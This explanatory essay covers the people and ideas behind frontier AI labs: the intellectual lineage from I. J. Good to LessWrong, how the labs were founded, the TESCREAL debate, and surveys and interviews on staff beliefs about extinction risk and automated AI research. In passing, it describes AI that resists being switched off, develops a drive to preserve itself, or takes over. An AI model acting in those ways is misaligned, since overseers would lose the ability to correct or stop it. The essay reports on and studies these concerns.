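# The psychology and culture of people who build frontier AI

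## Who builds frontier AI, and where did their ideas come from?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Elon Musk's xAI, Meta and several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek. The founders of the leading labs, and many of the people who work there, expect AI to match or exceed human ability at almost everything, and many of them also think it could kill everyone. Statisticians, science fiction writers, philosophers and the users of a few internet forums developed these beliefs over half a century, and the founders had usually absorbed them before they hired anyone.

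The workforces have grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which took both figures from the company's registration statement for its stock market listing. *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for the news site The Information, put that company at roughly 4,500 people in July 2026. Earlier that year, The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 by December, so either the hiring started late or the 4,500 figure was out of date. Alphabet's annual reports do not give a separate headcount for Google DeepMind. Many of these employees work in sales, support or administration. The people who design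 and train the models probably number a few thousand across all the labs.

Reliable figures on the staff's age, gender and training are scarce, and most claims about a typical employee rest on impressions. The closest thing to evidence on training is about AI safety researchers, only some of whom work at labs. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied these researchers, said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and that some were philosophers or physicists. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, and safety researchers cluster around both cities.

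Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though there is no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and other labs use different definitions. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task.

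Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with less and less human work. AI systems already do part of this work routinely. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But a model that writes code for engineers is still some way from designing its successor alone.

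Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The term came from academic philosophy and now appears in securities disclosures. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, and two people who give the same number may have reached it in different ways.

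### From the intelligence explosion to LessWrong

People have worried about losing control of machines for nearly as long as computers have existed. In a 1960 essay discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, people would come closer to a catastrophe in which the machines dominated. The labs inherited their argument from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. This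 "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not show that the loop would keep running. Each round might yield a smaller gain than the last, or might have to wait for slow experiments and scarce hardware. People in the field still argue about this. Good was also less gloomy than many of his later readers. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", as he wrote in a biographical note that the writer James Barrat later brought to light.

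In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the name "singularity" for this runaway change. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote books in which technology frees the mind from the body. In such stories, according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, upheaval comes before the paradise. Most computer scientists paid little attention to these ideas.

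Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He soon came to think that a superintelligence would not share human aims unless somebody worked out how to instill them, and he redirected the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to that problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research back to him and adds that many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the danger. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips may destroy humanity out of indifference, because people and everything they need are also raw material.

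Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009, and the rationalist community, a network of people who study how to reason well and have long worried about AI, formed around it. At about the same time, a group of philosophers and students in Oxford began effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Its early causes were malaria nets and deworming. Part of the movement then turned to AI, reasoning that if humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction might do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. They considered AI one of the most likely causes of extinction.

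Effective altruism brought money to this work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. Academics were slower to take alignment seriously. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of his colleagues had dismissed it as "very fringe". A young person with these worries in 2010 would have found little help in a computer science department, which left the forums, the institute and a few rich sympathisers.

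### How the labs began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They had trouble finding investors because AI had a poor commercial record and they had no product to show. Hassabis later said they needed a backer who liked very ambitious projects and could lose a few million without worrying. They looked for one at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. There they found Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, who already gave money to the institute and whose venture fund invested in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who later co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, also invested. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind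 Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres counts Tallinn's investment as evidence that believers in these ideas helped to start the race they now fear. The reluctance of ordinary investors also contributed, because it left DeepMind dependent on backers who already believed in these ideas.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. He came to fear that Google and its co-founder Larry Page would control AGI without taking the danger seriously. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied that this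 was probably worth a conversation, and in December the two of them, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring Altman to found OpenAI. His email to Musk partly supports this, since he clearly assumed that AGI was coming and that it mattered who built it first. But Musk was a potential funder who had publicly warned seven months earlier that AI developers were summoning a demon, so Altman may have been appealing to Musk's fears as well as expressing his own views.

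Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The next year the company set up a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020. In 2021 seven of them, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted. He gave this explanation years later, as a competitor of OpenAI, so it deserves less weight than Altman's email, which dates from the moment of decision. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud, led the second.

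Anthropic's ownership also reflects its founders' wariness of outsiders. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that after the stock market listing, the seven founders will jointly direct one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters. The company has defended this arrangement by arguing that control in fewer hands reduces AI's risks. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, started it in 2015 because they worried that control of AI would be concentrated at Google.

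Musk founded his next company out of the same suspicion, which he now directed at OpenAI as well. He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He said that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, that Page had been careless about safety, and that the world needed a third option that sought the truth. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence.

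OpenAI began partly from distrust of Google, and Anthropic and xAI partly from distrust of OpenAI. It is hard to say how large a part distrust played. People leave to start rivals in every lucrative industry, and with this much money and talent available, some of these splits would surely have happened even if the founders had never heard of Good or Yudkowsky. Good's and Yudkowsky's ideas added a moral reason to the commercial reasons for starting another company.

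### How the safety community sustains itself

By the time Anthropic opened, the community behind these ideas had its own training schemes, funders and places to publish. Ahmed studied it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), they treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep it going.

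The work began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, whose money would soon greatly expand a small field. Ahmed and her colleagues then analysed four ways the field's members develop ideas and pass them to newcomers: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary but recognisable undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to devote her career to the risks of AI. Her concern leads her to a job building large language models at a technology company, and she reads safety papers in her spare time.

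In interviews, Ahmed described the community's practices. Newcomers read a small canon that includes *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future. Researchers post findings on forums without peer review and build on each other's work quickly, because they think time is short. The community has founded its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, which inform the press and policymakers.

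Ahmed and her co-authors, who are open critics of the community, argue that it fuses moral conviction with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to see this before they can judge the claims. Ahmed is blunter in conversation. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that criticism of the community had grown but accountability had not, and on Overthink she said that many researchers regard its influential work as pseudo-scientific fear-mongering.

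There is good reason to accept the description, even without the verdict, because a more sympathetic publication gives much the same one. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that funders, non-profit researchers and lab staff share offices, friends and lovers in a handful of cities. It warns that groupthink can pass for truth there. It also gives the researchers' side, which is that peer review takes months and, as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, put it, three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

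*Field-building* leans towards describing a coherent community, whereas *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more disagreement in interviews with 17 AI safety experts, a small sample. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more opposed it than expected, and the interviews showed a field more divided on important questions than outsiders may infer. Ahmed's own anecdotes also suggest that people can share a culture without sharing conclusions. She met people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community, and professors who took FTX money to get out of teaching for a term and never asked what the donor believed.

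The community's subject, AI safety, has spread. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva reads this as a sign of whose lives the field counts. But some of the gap comes from the sorting instructions, which placed research on discrimination under ethics and research on misalignment and catastrophe under safety. A paper about racial harm would therefore tend to be classed as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. This affects the growth figures less, if at all.

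### The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

The most ambitious account of where the labs' ideas come from is also the most hostile. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models (she says the company fired her), wrote it with Torres, who spent ten years inside the movement before turning against it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that one bundle of ideologies drives the pursuit of AGI. The acronym covers seven:

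- transhumanism, the wish to re-engineer the human species through technology;
- extropianism, the form that organised transhumanism took around 1990;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway progress through self-improving AI;
- cosmism, which looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space;
- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

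In Truthdig, Torres argues that these movements belong together because they share many of the same people and a picture of the future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, both wrote to the extropians' mailing list long before either had a following. In the future the movements imagine, technology has ended scarcity and death, and trillions of digital people live among the stars. They hold that a friendly superintelligence is the fastest way to get there and that a hostile one would make that future permanently impossible. On this reading, "doomers", who want to stop AI development, and "accelerationists", who want to speed it up, disagree within one worldview. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is only half the explanation for the AI companies, maybe less, and that almost certainly nobody would be talking about AGI now without these ideologies.

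Gebru and Torres's most serious charge is that the movement's values come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, claims that racist, ableist and sexist attitudes from that tradition persist among the people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability. The evidence includes Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who presided over the British Eugenics Society. It also includes a racist message that Bostrom sent to the extropian list, for which he later apologised in part, and his listing of low birth rates among "intellectually talented individuals" as an existential risk. Gebru and Torres want engineers to stop pursuing AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test. Similar suspicions about motives are common among AI ethics researchers.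 *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some of them think elites dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them in lesser ways.

Critics reply that the bundle lumps together people who disagree. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay leads to deaths, share some assumptions. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon turn very strange, and that AI will determine much of it. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a creed. Plenty of effective altruists accept the arguments about AI risk and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres's definition makes the problem worse, since it counts anyone with links to more than one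 of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". Someone who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities would seem to qualify. Globaia does caution, in its guide to the thesis, that the thesis concerns the ideologies behind the race, and that many people in AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies.

Other critics object to inferring people's motives from their influences or the ancestry of their ideas. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that Democratic politics is no doubt influential in AI too, yet nobody includes it in the bundle. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, left-wing futurists who discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), put the words "conspiracy theories" in the title of their critique. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to people who attack TESCREAL, tracing their rhetoric to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments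 about determinism and Christian belief in a coming golden age. That objection seems fair. Few views would survive if descent from an old doctrine discredited them. Without that assumption, Huxley's presidency of a society around 1960 tells us little about why an engineer trains a model today.

The thesis combines several claims, some stronger than others. The historical claim is well supported for DeepMind, whose founders and first backers came through singularity circles, and reasonably well supported for Anthropic, which had effective altruist money. It fits OpenAI less well. The claim that nobody would be pursuing AGI without these movements is much weaker. Good published in 1965, and the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to launch AI as a field already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence. DeepSeek, which also names AGI as its goal, grew out of a Chinese hedge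 fund. Its founder may have got the idea from Silicon Valley, but that would mean people can adopt it without the rest of the bundle.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, starts from technological determinism, the belief that technology is an unstoppable force and the main driver of social change. It adds the belief that technical solutions are better than any other kind. Longtermism can then push people either towards alarm about extinction or towards seeing AGI as necessary for humanity's future. This account doesn't trace the ideas' historical lineage, and it has the advantage that anyone can check it against what executives say now.

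Neither frame applies to much of the workforce. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, many presumably from ordinary technology jobs. Bostrom's mailing-list posts from the 1990s are poor evidence of what these employees believe.

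## What do people inside the labs believe, and how is it known?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of frontier-lab employees about AI risk. The evidence about their beliefs comes from employees who speak publicly, an anthropologist's fieldwork, a small set of anonymous interviews, and surveys of AI researchers in general, few of whom work at the labs. These sources give different impressions of how worried a typical employee is, in large part because they cover different people.

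### Public warnings and fieldwork

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These numbers are hard to compare because Hubinger meant everyone dying within a decade, while Amodei gave no date and his phrase could cover disasters that most people survive. Axios adds that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

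Many of the people who speak out work on safety. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes several who supported Coxon, including Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Turner wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his day job had been to think about how to stop it. People who fear AI are more likely to apply for jobs like Turner's or Hubinger's, so their views may be less common among colleagues who, say, make the models run faster.

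Video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research have the same problem. Palisade has recorded 22 and published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety staff are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her too, because a lab pays her.

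Open letters reach more people. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories were a small minority of the total workforce, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone employed nearly 10,000 people by that autumn and staff at Meta signed too. But if most of them were researchers, they may have been a large share of the few thousand people who design and train the models. A signature is also weak evidence of a person's p(doom), because someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could still want such tools.

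Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale who had worked at an AI start-up, did fieldwork among machine learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Encoding the Future*, a description of the project from the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which helped fund it, says that two imagined futures circulate in this community, one in which humanity flourishes because of AI and one in which AI destroys civilisation. Kaplan studies how these futures figure in researchers' work and private lives, using interviews, media analysis and participant observation, which means joining in people's activities while studying them.

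According to an NYU institute's profile of Spencer Kaplan, a visiting scholar there, the people who build many of the most capable AI systems often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan is particularly interested in this tension, and his dissertation examines how these people then study and deploy the systems with methods from the human sciences and from the management of human workers. When Marketplace, an American business broadcaster, asked him in October 2026 to explain the wave of warnings, it compared the task to decoding an unfamiliar civilisation.

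Unlike a probability given on a survey, fieldwork can show how a belief affects someone's everyday life, but it can't show how common the belief is. Kaplan's subjects also come from a wider community than the labs' staff, so his work is better evidence about the culture around the labs than about the average employee.

### Twenty-five interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked about a narrower belief, that AI will take over AI research and might set off the kind of intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs, which they defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had left such labs. Nine were academics, from PhD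 students to professors, and the other five worked at large technology companies, a start-up or nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only five did not, so at least six of the eleven current and former lab scientists must have. In 18 interviews, participants feared that automation would speed up every other danger. In 17, they worried that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. In six, they raised the concentration of power, since whoever automates research first might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In another six, they raised the loss of human work or relevance, including the researchers' own.

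Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants in 16 interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 people must have both raised such doubts and ranked automated research among the worst risks. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research alone.

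Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In their detailed results, however, only ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, for example that it would vary by company. Field and colleagues do not explain why the two counts differ. The larger one may include people who expected labs to sell a weaker version and keep the strongest for themselves.

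The usual argument for secrecy was commercial, since releasing such a model helps competitors and uses scarce computing power that could go into the lab's own research. One former lab scientist suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. On the other side, a start-up founder said that people at the labs think mostly about superintelligence and forget that their employers need to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires products and growing revenue.

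The participants agreed less about what to do. They were divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw that a threshold precise enough to enforce might miss the danger it was meant to detect. Several participants preferred rules that would require labs to report how much of their research they had automated.

### Why labs and universities disagree

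The lab scientists mostly thought the path to automated AI research was clear and needed only steady improvements, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce an idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea beforehand. But not everyone fit this pattern. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab scientist expected gradual change and complained that people treat self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day.

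Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Some lab scientists attributed it to experience, since they had watched the models improve for years and had heard confident objections that later "turned out to be false", as one former lab scientist put it. Others pointed to differences in what people can safely discuss. Every participant at a frontier lab reported regular conversations about recursive improvement, and some said that leaders encouraged them. A university researcher who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot, and one lab scientist thought academics also feared for their funding. A professor said that academics take criticism as a sign of knowledge, and AI's long record of broken promises has given them much to criticize.

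The explanations less flattering to the labs were selection and money. Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs. Sceptics added that labs answer to investors rather than peer reviewers, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

Outsiders should give the lab scientists' forecasts extra weight if experience produced the divide, but not if selection or money did. Experience, selection and money probably all play some part, and 25 interviews cannot separate their effects. Later events have favoured the lab scientists on at least one point, as Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. But this doesn't settle the main disagreement, because participants on both sides had expected carrying out research to be easier for AI than choosing what to research.

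The study has only a few remarks about other countries. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, the Chinese social network, don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and want to make money. DeepSeek is an exception because it is pursuing AGI, and Field and colleagues interviewed nobody at a Chinese frontier lab. Participants with German and British perspectives described similar scepticism, and one PhD student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the country someone is in may matter less than whether they work at a lab.

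Field and colleagues recruited seven of the study's 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops on subjects that included self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for safety researchers that also funded the study. The researchers sought out contrarians, but people who had never thought much about the subject were unlikely to be included. Twenty out of 25 is therefore a poor estimate of the share of lab employees who hold this view, and the participants' reasons are more informative than the counts. One author developed the interview themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions into categories for the charts.

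### Surveys that mostly miss the labs

Larger surveys reach more researchers but can't show which of them work at frontier labs. Severin Field ran one such survey before the interview study. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks, and analysed 111 responses (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

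Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Large majorities still agreed on some points, such as the 77% who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

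Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also arise because worried people read more about the things that worry them. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous, and their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a five-minute reading is a weak test of whether people would change their minds if they knew more.

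Only about 18 of Field's respondents (16%) worked in industry, and he did not separate frontier labs from other companies. On a five-point scale, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. With so few people, the gap between industry and academia could easily be chance, but working in the AI industry doesn't by itself make someone a pessimist.

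The best-known survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, describes its latest round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and kept 1,580 responses. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The average was 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at frontier labs, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples.

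The wording of a question also matters. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the known faults of expert surveys, along with the possibility that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This can be consistent with a median of 10%, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern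 about AI spreading false information.

A public event at Harvard shows how much a survey's result can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before hearing the speakers, the median attendee put the risk at about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are also likely to be more worried about it than most.

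Newer surveys still reveal little about what lab employees believe. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Cybernews did not report lab employees' answers separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of the AI safety and ethics field, recruited participants through a conference and its authors' own networks, and acknowledges that it has too few industry researchers relative to their influence.

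One survey is open only to employees of frontier labs. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, designed it with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover what concerns employees have, how their companies handle them, and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report.

Such surveys are rare because employees have to trust that nobody can identify them, while AIWI has to know that they are really employees. AIWI therefore recruits through controlled entry points and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also describes checks that monitor "metadata on survey completion", and a nervous employee might notice the inconsistency. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. If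 many skip that one, AIWI will struggle to distinguish one company's culture from another's, though it says it does not want to rank them.

### When the job is just a job

All these studies depend on people who agreed to discuss AI risk or answer questions about it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the colleagues they are likely to miss. A LessWrong reader was astonished that lab leaders could warn of extinction while most of their employees didn't take the warnings seriously. Gao thought this was normal, and asked whether the average Amazon employee had strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. For most people, he wrote, a job is just a job. They avoid projects that look doomed and like working on exciting ones, but they care more about pay, family and whether their co-workers are pleasant.

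Gao also thought growth had made a shared outlook harder to keep. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and recruits from Google and Amazon had brought their old companies' cultures with them.

Gao's account is one man's impression of one company, and he offered part of it as a guess. But he could observe colleagues who would never volunteer for an interview about intelligence explosions. TechSpot reported that Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise said many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, though he thought people at Anthropic had. Gao's account also conflicts less with Field and colleagues' interviews than it first appears to. One of their lab scientists said that recursive improvement comes up at work even among people who don't believe in AGI, and an engineer can find those conversations interesting and then return to routine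 work.

Gao also said that many people who take existential risk seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a great deal often become stressed and leave. A lab's staff could therefore be less worried than the people it might have hired, even if working there changes nobody's opinion.

Suppose 1,000 people could take jobs at a lab. They hold three different views of the risk of catastrophe, and the more dangerous they think AI is, the less likely they are to join:

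| Estimate of the risk | Candidates | Share who join | Joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| 10% | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| 30% | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 33% | 330 |

The average estimate among the candidates is (300 × 1% + 400 × 10% + 300 × 30%) ÷ 1,000, or 13.3%. Among those who join, it is (180 × 1% + 120 × 10% + 30 × 30%) ÷ 330, or 6.9%. The average almost halves, though nobody changed their mind. The median falls even more, from 10% to 1%, because the least worried group makes up more than half of those who join.

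The numbers are invented, and a different lab could produce the opposite result. A company that advertises its concern about safety may attract worried people who would refuse to work anywhere else. If 10% of the least worried group and 60% of the most worried group joined, the average among the new staff would be 20.1%, above the candidates' 13.3%. Two labs could therefore recruit from the same graduating class and end up with very different cultures.

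People who leave shift the average again. If half of the 30 most worried joiners in the table quit from stress, the average among those who remain falls to 5.8%. An outsider who surveyed the lab then might conclude that working closely with the technology had reassured its builders. Testing that conclusion would require surveying the same people before they joined and again several years later, including those who had left.

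## What draws people to the work and keeps them there?

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer and former product manager at Substack, interviewed researchers at the frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers, about what they expected from AI and why they were building it. The interviews lasted about an hour each and were off the record, which probably made the researchers franker. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), a New York Times essay, Sun wrote that people in the technology industry told her in private how worried they were about jobs but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic".

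Sun told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that she had asked her interviewees how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare for the future. The teenager lives in a randomly chosen American state, gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone said they had no idea, and the answer was much the same among libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, whatever they think will happen after that.

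When she asked why they were building it anyway, the most common answer was the hope that AI, if it goes well, will cure every disease and make goods so cheap that people can live without working. Many also believed that somebody would build AGI whatever they did, so they might as well help it go better and secure a stake for themselves. A few influential people she met didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge.

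Sun hasn't published a count of these answers, and nobody can check off-the-record remarks. People also tend to give the reasons that reflect best on them. In one respect, the wish for a stake is more believable than the hope of curing disease, because a researcher gains nothing by admitting that wish to a journalist.

### Curiosity, cures and influence

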